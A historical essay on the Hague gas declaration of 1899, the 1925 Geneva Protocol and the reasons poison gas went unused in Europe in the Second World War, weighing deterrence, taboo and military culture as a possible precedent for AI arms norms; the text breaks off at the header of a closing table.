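# The 1925 Geneva Protocol and the Non-Use of Gas in the Second World War as a Precedent for AI Norms

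## The gas bans of 1899 and 1925: what they prohibited and what they allowed

In the Second World War the European powers held large stocks of poison gas but, apart from a few isolated incidents, did not use it in battle, even though they were fighting a total war in which they bombed cities and abandoned many other limits. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cite the case in arguing that states could similarly restrain some military uses of artificial intelligence.

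The main gas treaty of the time was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, a single page in which governments promised not to use gas or bacteriological weapons in war. "Gas" was the period's word for chemical weapons, which armies use to injure or kill with toxic chemicals such as chlorine, mustard gas and nerve agents. The Protocol banned only the use of these weapons, so its parties remained free to develop, make and stockpile them. It followed a narrower ban from 1899, which collapsed within nine months of the outbreak of the First World War.

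### The Hague declaration of 1899

Twenty-six states met at The Hague in 1899, at Russia's invitation, to limit armaments. They agreed on no limits to armies or budgets, but they adopted three declarations on new kinds of weapon, one of them on gas. In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, as published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the parties agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases".

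The word "projectiles" excludes gas released by any other means, and "sole object" excludes shells that carry gas together with shrapnel or explosive. The declaration was also binding only in a war between its parties, and it lapsed as soon as a state outside it joined either side. This was a large exception, because a war among great powers was likely to draw in outsiders. On a plain reading, the American entry in 1917 would have ended the declaration's force for the rest of the First World War, but by then it had none left.

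The delegates gave up little else. According to *The Peace Conference at the Hague*, an early account of the proceedings, they voted down bans on new high explosives and better field guns, failed to agree on automatic muskets, and set aside a Russian proposal to prohibit new means of destruction based on electricity and chemistry. Russia was the only great power willing to forgo an improvement in military efficiency. Yet the ban on gas shells passed, with only the United States voting against it. Britain had made its vote in favour conditional on unanimity, so it too stayed out until August 1907, according to the dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*.

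Richard Price, a political scientist who wrote a history of the chemical weapons taboo, explains why this ban succeeded where the others failed in BackStory's *The Thin Red Line*, a radio interview. He calls the ban "almost a throwaway" because nobody had gas shells, so states gave up nothing by promising not to fire them. The historian Jean Pascal Zanders (2025) notes in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that the delegates debated the gas declaration at length but passed a separate ban on poison and poisoned weapons without any discussion. The long debate fits a little awkwardly with Price's reading, but delegates can debate at length even when little is at stake, and the pattern of votes fits his reading well.

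Captain Alfred Mahan, the American naval delegate, argued that the delegates should vote against the ban because they knew too little about gas shells. None was in practical use, so nobody could tell whether the shells would prove decisive or would injure men more than was necessary to disable them. Delegates could "vote intelligently on the subject", he said, only after someone had built a working gas shell. He added that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel and perfidious too, yet every navy now used them. He also found it illogical to object to gassing men when everyone accepted torpedoing an ironclad at midnight and drowning four or five hundred of its crew.

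This is hard to fault as a point about evidence, but if Price is right, the ignorance Mahan complained of also made agreement possible, since a general staff that knows what a weapon can do also knows what it would be giving up. States find it easier to sign a pre-emptive ban, one adopted before the weapon exists or has been used, because they know so little about the weapon. The American refusal did draw disapproval. Price (1995), in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, quotes a member of the American commission who had noticed "a certain disposition" at the conference "to attach odium" to the American position.

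### How the ban collapsed, 1914–1918

By 1914 Germany, France, Russia, Austria-Hungary and Britain were all parties to the 1899 ban. The ban then broke down in stages, and at each stage a government could cite its wording to defend what it had done.

French troops used tear-gas grenades in 1914. *Banning Poison Gas and Germ Warfare* (Bunn, 1969) recounts that France maintained tear gas was neither "asphyxiating" nor "deleterious". Germany fired shells containing irritants and pointed out that the shells also scattered shrapnel, so spreading gas was not their sole object. These early irritants achieved little on the battlefield but may have mattered more as precedent. *Drugs as Chemical Weapons*, a review of incapacitating chemicals, says they seemingly "legalised" the lethal agents that followed.

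On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 cylinders and let the wind carry about 170 tons of chlorine into the Allied trenches. Germany argued, correctly, that a cylinder is not a projectile. But the German army had already fired gas shells, which were projectiles, and Germany had needed a different exemption, the one about shrapnel, to excuse them. Respect for the declaration's wording therefore probably did not guide the choice of cylinders. Germany eventually also argued, Price says in the BackStory interview, that gas was more humane than bayonets and high explosive.

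Writers still disagree about whether the attack was illegal. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* calls it a clear violation of the Hague agreements, while Nonproliferation eLearning's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* says it circumvented the prohibition. The answer depends largely on whether the separate Hague ban on poison covered chlorine. Zanders doubts that the delegates of 1899 thought it did, because they understood "poison" to mean naturally occurring substances and saw asphyxiating gases as a product of modern industry that needed its own rule.

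Britain, France, Russia, Italy and later the United States responded with gas of their own, and Austria-Hungary used it on Germany's side. The armies moved on from chlorine to phosgene and mustard gas. *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* puts the output of the five largest producers at more than 200,000 tons. Gas appealed partly because it was cheap. NDU Press (2020) quotes the developer of one British gas weapon, who calculated that mass production would bring the price of killing Germans down to sixteen shillings each. A 1930 newspaper article in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive, observed that most later gas shells also held a high-explosive charge, which put them outside the declaration because of its "sole object" clause.

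Despite this effort, gas caused only about one per cent of the war's military deaths, on the usual estimates. According to The Trench, Zanders's website, British records list 180,983 soldiers as gassed, of whom at most 6,062 (3.3 per cent) died. After the war, defenders of gas cited such figures in its favour. The military writer B. H. Liddell Hart, who had been gassed, recommended it as the more humane weapon, and in 1926 the American Legion, the main veterans' organisation in the United States, called it "one of the most humane weapons of warfare".

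Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, argues that the 1899 declaration had one lasting effect, which its drafters did not intend. Because a ban already existed, any use of gas was controversial, even against soldiers, whereas people condemned other weapons mainly for particular uses, such as attacks on civilians or the shipwrecked. Crossbows, firearms and submarines had each caused horror when they first appeared and then become ordinary. Gas started on the same path, but civilians had rarely encountered it during the First World War, so they did not get used to it as they later did to bombing, and their fear of it did not fade. On this account, the taboo, a shared judgement that using the weapon is illegitimate whatever its military value, owes a good deal to chance. States made a promise in 1899 that they gave up little to make, and lucky timing followed. The argument is hard to test,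 since nobody can rerun the century without the declaration, but it does explain why gas drew more condemnation than shells, which killed far more men.

### From Versailles to Geneva

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from making or importing poison gas. Article 171 referred in passing to the use of such gases "being prohibited", as if this were already settled law for all countries.

In July 1920 Britain asked the new League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, to take up the question of gas warfare, and the League's council passed it to a commission of military officers. Zanders quotes their reply in a book chapter also titled *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The officers wrote that gas was a fundamentally cruel method of war, "though not more so than certain other methods commonly employed", so long as armies used it only on combatants. Against civilians it would be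 "barbarous and inexcusable". They added that limits on peacetime production would not prevent wartime use, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. The commission's president then conceded that nobody could confine gas to a defined area, which undermined the distinction between using it on combatants and using it on civilians. The British politician Lord Robert Cecil, who represented South Africa in the League's assembly, raised this contradiction the following year and warned of aircraft dropping gas on cities.

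Meanwhile the United States had called a conference of the naval powers in Washington. Its committee on gas reasoned that no one could control production, since most toxic chemicals had industrial uses, and that the best available rule was to allow gas against military targets and forbid it against cities. American diplomats blocked this proposal and substituted a complete ban on use, which became Article V of a treaty signed in February 1922. The United States Senate consented without a dissenting vote. But France objected to the treaty's restrictions on submarines and refused to ratify it, so it never took effect.

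In May 1925 the League opened a conference in Geneva on the international arms trade, and the American delegation proposed adding poison gas to the list of controlled exports. According to Zanders, the delegates could not separate war chemicals from commercial ones because they were the same compounds. Smaller states objected that an export ban would leave them unable to retaliate while countries with large chemical industries went on producing. The delegates also concluded that, despite the Versailles and Washington treaties, no global ban on gas warfare existed. They dropped the trade question, put the wording of Article V of the Washington treaty into a separate protocol, and added bacteriological warfare at Poland's urging. The protocol, signed on 17 June 1925, banned only the use of these weapons, since control of production and trade had proved too difficult.

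### The Protocol clause by clause

The preamble condemns gas warfare in broad terms: it names "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and then adds any liquid, material or device that works in a similar way. This wording disposes of the excuses of 1914 and 1915. It does not matter whether the gas comes from a shell or a cylinder, or whether the shell also contains explosive. (Tear gas remained arguable, and the United States later maintained that the Protocol did not cover riot-control agents.)

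In the operative clause, the parties accept the prohibition, extend it to bacteriological methods, and "agree to be bound as between themselves". Those last words make the Protocol a contract among its parties. Zanders explains that it therefore did not protect a state that had not joined, a colony or an insurgent group, and that a party attacked with gas could respond with gas.

The Protocol does not provide for inspections or penalties. *Geneva Protocol*, a summary by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes compliance as voluntary. A government worried about cheating could protect itself only by keeping its own gas, which the Protocol allowed.

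When they joined, many governments stated explicitly that they could retaliate with gas. France, the first major power to ratify, declared that the Protocol would cease to bind it towards any enemy "whose armed forces or whose allies" broke the ban. Britain and the Soviet Union made similar declarations. These no-first-use reservations were broad because a gas attack by one member of an alliance could also free the reserving state to use gas against that member's allies.

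Price holds that the no-first-use rule came from the reservations to the Protocol, not from its text, while Zanders finds it in the Protocol itself, read as a contract. For most countries the two readings have the same result. But Germany, as NTI notes, entered no reservation, so its right to retaliate in kind depended entirely on the contractual reading.

The dates on which the main belligerents of 1939–45 became parties come from the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the Geneva Protocol.

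| State | Became a party |
|---|---|
| France | 10 May 1926 |
| Italy | 3 April 1928 |
| Soviet Union | 5 April 1928 |
| Poland | 4 February 1929 |
| Germany | 25 April 1929 |
| China | 24 August 1929 |
| United Kingdom | 9 April 1930 |
| Japan | 21 May 1970 |
| United States | 10 April 1975 |

When war broke out in Europe in 1939, the Protocol covered all the main European belligerents. Each could lawfully hold as much gas as it liked but could not lawfully use it first against another party, and each expected to be free to retaliate in kind. Japan and the United States had signed in 1925 but not ratified, so they were not parties.

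The American absence is odd, given that American diplomats had pushed for the ban in both Washington and Geneva. Bunn attributes it largely to complacency. After the easy 1922 vote, Secretary of State Frank Kellogg did little to win over senators, while the army's Chemical Warfare Service organised the opposition, enlisting veterans' groups, the American Chemical Society and the chemical industry. Senator James Wadsworth told his colleagues that belligerents would abandon the Protocol in wartime and that gas was more humane than many other weapons. The treaty's managers withdrew it without a vote.

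The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 closes most of these gaps. It bans development, production and stockpiling as well as use. Each state separately undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon, so a violation by one state does not release the others. By the end of 2013 only six states remained outside the Convention, according to Price. The Protocol is still in force, with 147 parties as of June 2025 by Zanders's count. Most of the parties that had reserved a right to retaliate have withdrawn the reservation to avoid contradicting the later treaties. NTI lists China, India, Israel, both Koreas and the United States among those that have kept one.

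## Why gas stayed unused on European battlefields, 1939–45

The belligerents made most of their gas after the war had started. Britain had 500 tons of mustard gas in 1939 and 41,000 tons by the end, along with 14,000 tons of phosgene and tear gases, according to Aspects of History's *Churchill and Mustard Gas*. The American Chemical Warfare Service lived on about $1.5 million a year in the mid-1930s, then received a billion dollars in 1942. The historian Barton Bernstein, in American Heritage's *Why We Didn’t Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985), gives these totals for production by mid-1945:

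| Country | Gas produced (tons) |
|---|---|
| United States | 135,000 |
| Germany | 70,000 |
| Britain | 40,000 |
| Japan | 7,500 |

Other counts differ a little. *History of Chemical and Biological Warfare*, a chapter in an American military medical textbook, credits Germany with 78,000 tons. About 12,000 of those were tabun, the first of the nerve agents, which kill by disrupting the nervous system. Germany also made about 1,000 pounds of sarin, reportedly five times as toxic as tabun. American chemical officers studied German preparations closely before the war but missed the nerve agents.

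"Non-use" here refers to combat. Germany committed genocide with gas, murdering Jews and other prisoners in gas chambers, but the treaties and threats described below concerned fighting between armed forces. A few campaigners urged President Roosevelt to threaten Germany with gas warfare unless the killing stopped. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the matter was outside their responsibilities.

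### Near misses and warnings

Gas did injure people in the European war on a few occasions. In September 1939 Polish engineers mined a bridge at Jasło with mustard gas, which harmed a small number of German soldiers, and Poland accused Germany of dropping mustard bombs on Warsaw. Neither side followed up. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari released mustard gas from an Allied ship. Richard Overy's review of Marion Girard Dorsey's *Holding Their Breath* in EuropeNow describes how strenuously the Allies tried to hide what had happened. Stocks held for retaliation were always risky because an enemy who discovered them might assume they were about to be used and strike first. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro argues that accidents are a main reason why wartime limits fail, since states that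 want to keep a limit can still break it by accident.

Britain considered using gas first in the summer of 1940. General Sir John Dill, the head of the army, proposed using it against German troops as they landed on British beaches. Major-General Henderson objected that this would betray British principles, but Churchill sided with Dill, according to the once-secret files described in The Herald's *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay*. By 28 September Churchill was writing "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply", in a minute quoted in the Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940). Either he had changed his mind or he saw a difference between gassing invaders on a beach and gassing civilians in a German city, the subject of the September minute. Germany never invaded, so it is not known whether Britain would have used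 gas on the beaches.

The two sides also traded warnings. In May 1942 Churchill, who feared that Germany would use gas against the Soviet Union, publicly promised to retaliate against German cities. A month later Roosevelt's *Statement on Japanese Use of Poison Gas* (1942) threatened Japan with "retaliation in kind". When Churchill heard a rumour in April 1943 that Germany planned to use gas on the eastern front, he offered Stalin a second promise by telegram (Churchill Archives Centre, 1943). Dunn's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1943) records that Roosevelt at first saw no useful purpose in adding to it. On 8 June, however, Roosevelt declared that the United States would not use gas unless its enemies used it first, and he promised full retaliation if they did. Berlin radio promptly denied that the Axis planned to use gas, according to the Evening Post's *German Repudiation* (1943).

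Churchill considered using gas again in July 1944, after German V-1 flying bombs had killed 2,700 people in Britain. He asked his military advisers to study drenching the cities of the Ruhr with it, but said he would do so only if it was a matter of life or death or would shorten the war by a year. He wanted the study done by "sensible people", not "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists". The chiefs of staff advised against using gas. They thought it would not decide the war and would divert aircraft from ordinary bombing, which they considered more effective. They also warned that Germany would probably retaliate against England and might use gas on prisoners of war. Churchill was unconvinced but gave way, complaining that he could not take on "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

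### Fear of retaliation

In his July minute, Churchill wrote that Germany had held back from using gas only because it feared retaliation. In January 1945 he told the House of Commons that the prospect of "tenfold retaliation" had protected Britain, not any moral scruple on the enemy's part (Hansard, 1945). His public answer was also a threat, so he had reasons to give it whether or not it was true, but he had given the same explanation privately in the minute.

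In *Churchill and Gas* (2013), Julian Lewis, a Conservative politician who wrote a study of British military planning in the 1940s, attributes restraint on both sides entirely to mutual deterrence and says the Geneva Protocol had virtually no effect. He notes that the chiefs' report of July 1944 rejected gas on purely military grounds. The report is weaker evidence than it looks, because Churchill had already told his advisers that it was "absurd to consider morality on this topic".

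A reference work from ABC-CLIO traces Germany's non-use mostly to Hitler's advisers, who were certain that Britain and the United States were similarly armed. They were right about mustard gas but wrong if they also had nerve agents in mind, in which case deterrence rested partly on a mistake. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, agrees that fear of retaliation significantly influenced at least the armed forces, but adds that Germany was playing down gas anyway. Many of the newest agents were not in deliverable form when war began, conventional attacks were succeeding, and raw materials were running short.

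Japan may be the clearest case of deterrence. Its army used gas in China, but its chief of staff prohibited it when the army moved into French Indochina in July 1941, presumably because Western powers could retaliate with gas, according to Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005).

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how retaliation restrains a government that has no scruples. Suppose that a government values each period of mutual restraint at 3, a period in which it alone uses gas at 5, and a period in which both sides use gas at 1. The enemy answers one period after the first attack, and both sides then use gas for the rest of the war. Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the weight the government puts on the next period relative to the present one.

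- Restraint is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − *w*).
- First use is worth 5 + *w* + *w*² + …, which sums to 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Restraint is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, or when *w* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

In this model, threats of harsher retaliation make restraint easier to sustain. If "tenfold retaliation" makes mutual use worth −3 instead of 1, the required weight falls to 2/8, or 0.25, so even a fairly short-sighted government holds back. If the enemy cannot retaliate at all, the first user gets 5 every period and no value of *w* produces restraint. A government that expects to be overrun next month has a *w* close to zero, which fits Britain's beach plan of 1940 rather well.

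Deterrence does not explain Germany's restraint in 1945 well. That January, Churchill answered a question in the Commons about an enemy "now that he is being cornered", and by April Hitler's government had almost no future left to protect, yet it still did not use gas. The officers who would have had to carry out the order may have been thinking about their own lives after the war, or Germany may no longer have had the aircraft and fuel to do much. Neither explanation is deterrence between governments in the ordinary sense.

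The calculation also depends on both sides knowing what counted as breaking the limit, although they never negotiated one during the war. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "no gas" was a focal point, a simple and conspicuous line on which rivals can converge without talking. "Some gas" could not have worked this way, because a rule allowing gas only against soldiers, for example, or only in defence, would have left each side guessing how much the other would tolerate, and where.

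The Protocol's unclear limits caused an argument among the Allies in 1944. Shortly before the Normandy landings, the British chiefs worried that General Eisenhower's decision to use white phosphorus would violate the Protocol and provoke Germany into using gas. Phosphorus was legal for making smoke or starting fires but perhaps illegal as a weapon against people, and the Ministry of Defence found it difficult "to draw a firm line" between these uses. Eisenhower went ahead, and Germany did not respond with gas.

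### Why gas and not firebombing?

Germany and Britain could also retaliate against each other's bombing, but each bombed the other's cities anyway. Richard Price and the political scientist Nina Tannenwald build their case on this in *Norms and Deterrence* (1996). They ask why fear of retaliation with gas should have restrained governments any more than fear of incendiary raids or of submarine attacks on civilian shipping. Deterrence theory assumes that certain weapons inspire a special dread. Overy finds the same paradox in Dorsey's history and says the origins of the dread "are not entirely clear".

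Price and Tannenwald trace the non-use of gas partly to the gas lobby. In the 1920s the chemical industry and the military's gas specialists, especially in Britain and the United States, exaggerated what gas could do in order to win tariffs and save their departments. Opponents of gas were describing the same horrors, so nobody contradicted the lobby in time, and its campaign backfired by helping to produce the bans. Masks and other defensive measures actually worked better against gas than against any other recent offensive weapon.

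Price and Tannenwald also argue that moral opposition worked indirectly, through its effect on military preparation. Histories of the subject commonly say that armies were not ready for gas warfare in 1939, and some conclude that law and morality had little immediate effect on wartime decisions. Price and Tannenwald trace the unreadiness itself to the stigma against gas. Armies often adopt weapons they at first resisted, but Price and Tannenwald think the stigma prevented this with gas, so that by 1939 it had never become a standard weapon.

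This is plausible but hard to prove, since it depends on what armies would have done without the stigma. Schelling's argument also partly explains, without appealing to moral dread, why air forces firebombed cities but did not use gas. Air forces were always going to bomb something, and the step from a factory to the houses around it was small, but a side that had used no gas could not use even a little without everyone noticing. The two accounts overlap, though, since "no gas" was conspicuous partly because governments had spent a quarter of a century condemning gas and signing treaties against it.

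### American planning against Japan

Separating the effect of the taboo from that of deterrence requires a case where gas would have helped and the enemy could not retaliate. Price and Tannenwald offer the Pacific war as one. They write that the United States did not use gas on Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, although there was no threat of retaliation and gas would have been enormously effective. American tests support the claim about effectiveness, since gas would have worked against the caves by even the most cautious assessments. The claim about retaliation is more or less true, but only for the last three months of the war.

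In December 1943, after the United States had suffered more than 3,400 casualties in four days at Tarawa, Major General William Porter, head of the Chemical Warfare Service, asked his superiors to start using gas. He argued that Japan could not retaliate because the Americans controlled the air. Major General Thomas Handy of the army's Operations Division replied that Germany could, and that nothing should give it an excuse to use gas against the coming landings in France. In early 1945 General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, wanted to use gas in the invasion of Okinawa. He later said that the main obstacle was British fear of what Germany might do in its last weeks. Using gas against Japan thus still risked retaliation, but from Germany in Europe. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* argues more generally that American policy mirrored the alliance that controlled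 it.

Germany surrendered on 8 May, and within weeks several senior Americans were pressing to use gas against Japan. General Joseph Stilwell thought the United States could avoid the stigma by attacking only military targets (a "some gas" rule, in Schelling's terms). Marshall told the secretary of war on 29 May that gas was no less humane than phosphorus and flamethrowers. General Douglas MacArthur saw no reason not to use it immediately. In a June paper, the Operations Division warned that Japan might retaliate against civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea, though only to a limited extent. So for this short period Price and Tannenwald are nearly right that there was no threat, at least to Americans.

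Roosevelt's 1943 pledge was still an obstacle. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, cited it against Marshall. He had earlier told Roosevelt that gas and germ warfare would violate "every Christian ethic". The navy and the air force preferred their own plans for defeating Japan by blockade and bombing. Marshall apparently never took the matter to President Truman. Japan surrendered in August, before the invasion in which the army had hoped to use gas.

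Bernstein concludes that breaking the pledge would have damaged American prestige by more than gas was worth. But he also thinks Truman might have given way if the war had continued into the winter. About 75 per cent of Americans opposed first use around the time of Tarawa, but by June 1945 support had climbed to nearly 40 per cent. This looks like a taboo that made gas politically harder to use but was weakening as casualties mounted. Three months is also a short test, and the operation that would have settled the matter never took place.

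### Military culture

Legro explains the non-use of gas by the organizational culture of the armed services, meaning each service's settled beliefs about how wars should be fought. These beliefs shape what a service buys, trains for and recommends to its government. His 1996 study, *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step*, covers eight national decisions on submarine warfare, the bombing of cities, and gas. Governments had tried to restrict all three before the war, but only the limit on gas lasted. The naval powers had agreed, for example, that a submarine must see a merchant crew to safety before sinking their ship. Germany dropped this rule within the first year of the war, and the United States dropped it on the day of Pearl Harbor.

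Legro compares culture with a "realist" account in which states keep or break limits according to the relative advantage they expect. In his tables culture matches seven of the eight outcomes and realism three. On gas alone culture matches three of three and realism one. (That leaves culture with four of the five decisions on submarines and bombing, and realism with two.)

Legro classifies the military cultures of Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union as all inclined towards restraint in using gas. The British services regarded gas as a distasteful sideline and prepared mainly to retaliate. The German army planned for fast offensives and associated gas with the static warfare it wanted to avoid. *Poison Gas in War*, a wartime article in The New Republic, pointed out that mustard gas would have slowed the Germans on ground they meant to cross. Legro sees the Red Army as similarly committed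 to the offensive, keeping gas for retaliation. It did not use gas even during the retreats of 1941, when it had strong reason to try anything that might help.

The British case only partly fits Legro's account. Churchill's remark about uniformed defeatists supports it, since he wanted to use gas and his officers did not. But in 1940 the head of the army himself proposed using gas first. The American army, which is not among the three gas cases, fits even less well. In 1945 its most senior generals wanted to use gas, and a promise Roosevelt had made before his death helped to stop them.

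The study also rests on only eight cases, which Legro coded himself, knowing how each had turned out. The Soviet archives were largely closed to him, and he left Japan out. Realism's low score does not count against deterrence as Churchill understood it, because Legro's version of realism concerns relative advantage. He treats fear of reprisal as common to all three kinds of warfare, and so unable to explain why their outcomes differed. This reasoning holds only if governments feared gas reprisals about as much as reprisals by bomber or submarine, which Price and Tannenwald would deny.

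### What would separate the explanations

Most historians attribute the non-use of gas to a combination of causes. Price and Tannenwald quote a 1971 history by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that lists three: mutual warnings of retaliation, a general abhorrence of gas reinforced by public opinion and the Protocol, and the unpreparedness of the armed forces.

Others add that gas was not very useful. Admiral Ernest King, the American naval chief, thought it less effective than high explosive "pound for pound", and the British Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Chemical Warfare* (1941) recorded the Naval Staff's view that ships did not need it to fight each other. John Pancake argued in a letter answering Bernstein's article, printed in American Heritage's *Poison Gas*, that gas needs clear weather and almost no wind. Bernstein replied in the same piece that the practical problems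 were serious but had not seemed to worry Marshall or MacArthur.

The usefulness of gas depended largely on who was attacking. In 1940 and 1941, it would mostly have hindered Germany's own attacks. In June 1944, Germany was defending a coast against a landing, and an American army expert later estimated that gas could have delayed the invasion by six months. Low military value therefore explains Germany's restraint fairly well in the early years, but hardly explains it in Normandy. Fear of retaliation is a much better explanation there, because by then the Allies had large stocks of gas and control of the air.

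In the illustrative calculation, low value and moral odium also have the same effect. If either lowers the value of first use from 5 to 4, the weight needed for restraint falls from one half to one third, and an observer who sees only the restraint cannot tell which was responsible. Telling them apart requires records of what officials recommended and the reasons they gave in private. Such records exist for Britain and the United States. The staff papers deal mainly with retaliation and military usefulness, while moral objections came from individuals such as Henderson and Leahy. The Axis record is much thinner, and Overy names it as the main gap in Dorsey's account. German papers from the summer of 1944 would be especially useful if they showed whether anyone proposed using gas in Normandy and why the idea went no further. Soviet papers from 1941 could show whether the Red Army held back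 because it feared German retaliation, because it was unprepared, or because nobody thought gas would stop tanks.

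## Where the ban failed: Ethiopia, China, Yemen and the Iran–Iraq war

The main belligerents in Europe all had gas. In four wars elsewhere, one side used gas, or very probably did, against people who had little or no gas to retaliate with.

### Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935 and turned to gas in December, when an Ethiopian counter-offensive cut some of its supply lines. According to a 1971 history by the Stockholm institute SIPRI, aircraft first dropped mustard gas in bombs. Each bomb contaminated a circle of 10 or 20 metres and left visible fragments, so Ethiopian soldiers learned to walk round the contaminated ground. From late January 1936, groups of aircraft sprayed the gas over areas too wide to escape. By March some ambulance units were treating a hundred or more gas cases a day. The Italians sprayed the ground beside their columns to prevent ambushes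 and sprayed retreating armies to break them up. SIPRI judges that gas probably shortened the war without changing who won.

*The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War* (Grip and Hart, 2009) cites a Soviet estimate that gas caused 15,000 of Ethiopia's 50,000 casualties. Emperor Haile Selassie told the League of Nations that mustard gas had killed tens of thousands. Grip and Hart doubt that anyone will ever establish accurate numbers.

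Both states were parties to the Geneva Protocol, though Ethiopia had only just joined. Grip and Hart date its accession to 20 September 1935, while the Dutch Treaty Database gives 7 October, four days after the invasion began. Under the Protocol's text, an accession took effect only when France notified the other parties, which probably explains the difference. Both dates are before the first confirmed gas attack. Ethiopia had no gas to retaliate with, and many of its soldiers fought barefoot or in sandals.

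Italy argued that the Protocol allowed gas as a reprisal for war crimes, and accused the Ethiopians of using dumdum bullets and attacking non-combatants. *Force versus law* (1998), a study of the Red Cross in the war, calls this justification a lie. On 27 October Mussolini had justified gas as a last resort "to overcome enemy resistance", and did not mention the enemy's methods until 28 December.

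Drawing on archives in several countries, Carnevale (2023) shows in *Proteste inascoltate* that the great powers opposed Ethiopia's request for an impartial League inquiry. Britain and France still hoped for Italian help against Germany. The ICRC had reports from its own delegates but made no public protest. Its head of secretariat, whom Italy had decorated the previous November, had access to those reports but doubted that Italy was using gas. The Italian government admitted the gas attacks in 1996.

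### Japan in China, 1937–45

Japan's army used gas in China for most of the war. The Chinese government claimed 889 incidents before 1939. Much of the gas was an irritant smoke released from candles, and a Japanese division stockpiled some 18,000 of them along nine kilometres of front for one attack in July 1938. According to Japanese training pamphlets quoted by SIPRI, the smoke was used to drive troops out of cover. In one action, ten smoke shells forced Chinese troops out of a wood, and ordinary shrapnel then killed them in the open. The pamphlets also record that some men who breathed the smoke bled from the nose and mouth and suffocated.

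After the war Japanese officers admitted using irritants but denied using anything deadlier. They had reason to worry about a war crimes tribunal, and many reports contradict them. An American officer investigated the fighting at Ichang in October 1941, where the Chinese reported 1,600 gas casualties, 600 of them fatal. Laboratory tests identified mustard gas and lewisite, another blistering agent. In May 1942 Japanese troops reportedly discharged gas into tunnels where peasants were hiding and killed about 800. A Soviet source attributes up to 10 per cent of Chinese losses in several battles to gas, but there is no reliable total for the war.

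China had joined the Protocol, but Japan had not. Japan maintained in any case that international law permitted irritants, because they caused neither death nor permanent injury. Chinese troops had almost no protection against gas until the United States entered the war. The one Japanese report of Chinese gas shells dates from 1938, and SIPRI suggests the Chinese had captured the shells.

China protested to the League in 1937 and 1938 with little effect. Roosevelt's threat of June 1942 was the strongest response from any government, yet reports of lethal gas in China continued into late 1943. The Japanese used only irritant candles and a few cyanide grenades against American troops, who could retaliate with gas. Junior officers and individual soldiers used these weapons, apparently without approval from the high command.

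### Egypt in Yemen, 1963–67

Egypt sent an army to support the republican side in Yemen's civil war, and from 1963 the royalists accused it of using gas. The press reported at least forty attacks. Casualty figures exist for fewer than half of these, and SIPRI adds them up to at least 1,400 dead and about 900 severely gassed. Most of the reports came from royalist sources. Egypt denied them all and offered to accept a United Nations mission. A few years later, SIPRI thought the published evidence did not completely substantiate any of the allegations.

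The best evidence of gas use in Yemen dates from 1967. The ICRC reported that an air raid on the village of Ketaf that January killed about 120 people, and evidence from its staff suggested a lung irritant such as phosgene and a blistering agent such as mustard gas. NTI (2016) lists 74 deaths at Gahar and 24 at Gadafa from two attacks on 10 May. The royalists had no gas, and Yemen did not join the Protocol until 1971.

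This time the Red Cross publicly condemned the use of gas twice, but governments did less. The Soviet Union blocked condemnation of its Egyptian ally in the Security Council, according to the Weatherhead Center's *Forgotten Gas Attacks in Yemen Haunt Syria Crisis*. Hansard (1967) records a British minister telling the House of Lords that the government deplored the gas but doubted that raising it at the United Nations would help. According to *Chemical Weapons*, a review of Jonathan Tucker's history *War of Nerves* in Issues in Science and Technology, the United States held back because it did not want to draw attention to its own use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

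### Iraq against Iran and the Kurds, 1983–88

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and was using gas regularly by 1983, when Iranian offensives had put it on the defensive. It later told United Nations inspectors that it had used about 1,800 tonnes of mustard gas, 140 of tabun and more than 600 of sarin. Estimates of Iranian gas casualties range from about 50,000 to 100,000. Iraq also gassed its own Kurdish citizens, most notoriously at Halabja in March 1988, where between 3,200 and 5,000 people died.

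Iraq and Iran had both been parties to the Protocol for about half a century. In 1984, United Nations experts confirmed that mustard gas and tabun had been used. Two years later the Security Council issued a statement condemning Iraq by name but imposed no penalty. According to Tucker, the United States, other Western countries and many Arab states feared an Iranian victory more than the use of gas.

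Iran may have used gas in the war, but nobody has publicly proved a particular attack. Scharre and Lamberth are therefore too confident when they write that both sides used gas, and the phrase "both sides" hides the fact that Iraq used far more. American intelligence agencies also concluded that Iran had used gas on a small scale, and in 1987 United Nations doctors examined Iraqi soldiers with gas injuries. But the doctors could not establish whose gas it was, and Iraqi gas blowing back would explain the injuries equally well. American officials suggested in 1988 that Iranian gas shells had also hit Halabja, but survivors described Iraqi aircraft. Iran says that it developed a chemical weapons capability late in the war and never used it.

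### Retaliation and legal obligation

The dates below for when each state joined the Protocol come from the Dutch Treaty Database. Other lists differ by weeks or months for Ethiopia, China and Iran, but the differences do not affect which states had joined by the time the gas attacks began.

| User and victim | Gas casualties | Parties to the Protocol | Could the victim reply with gas? | Response of other states |
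|---|---|---|---|---|
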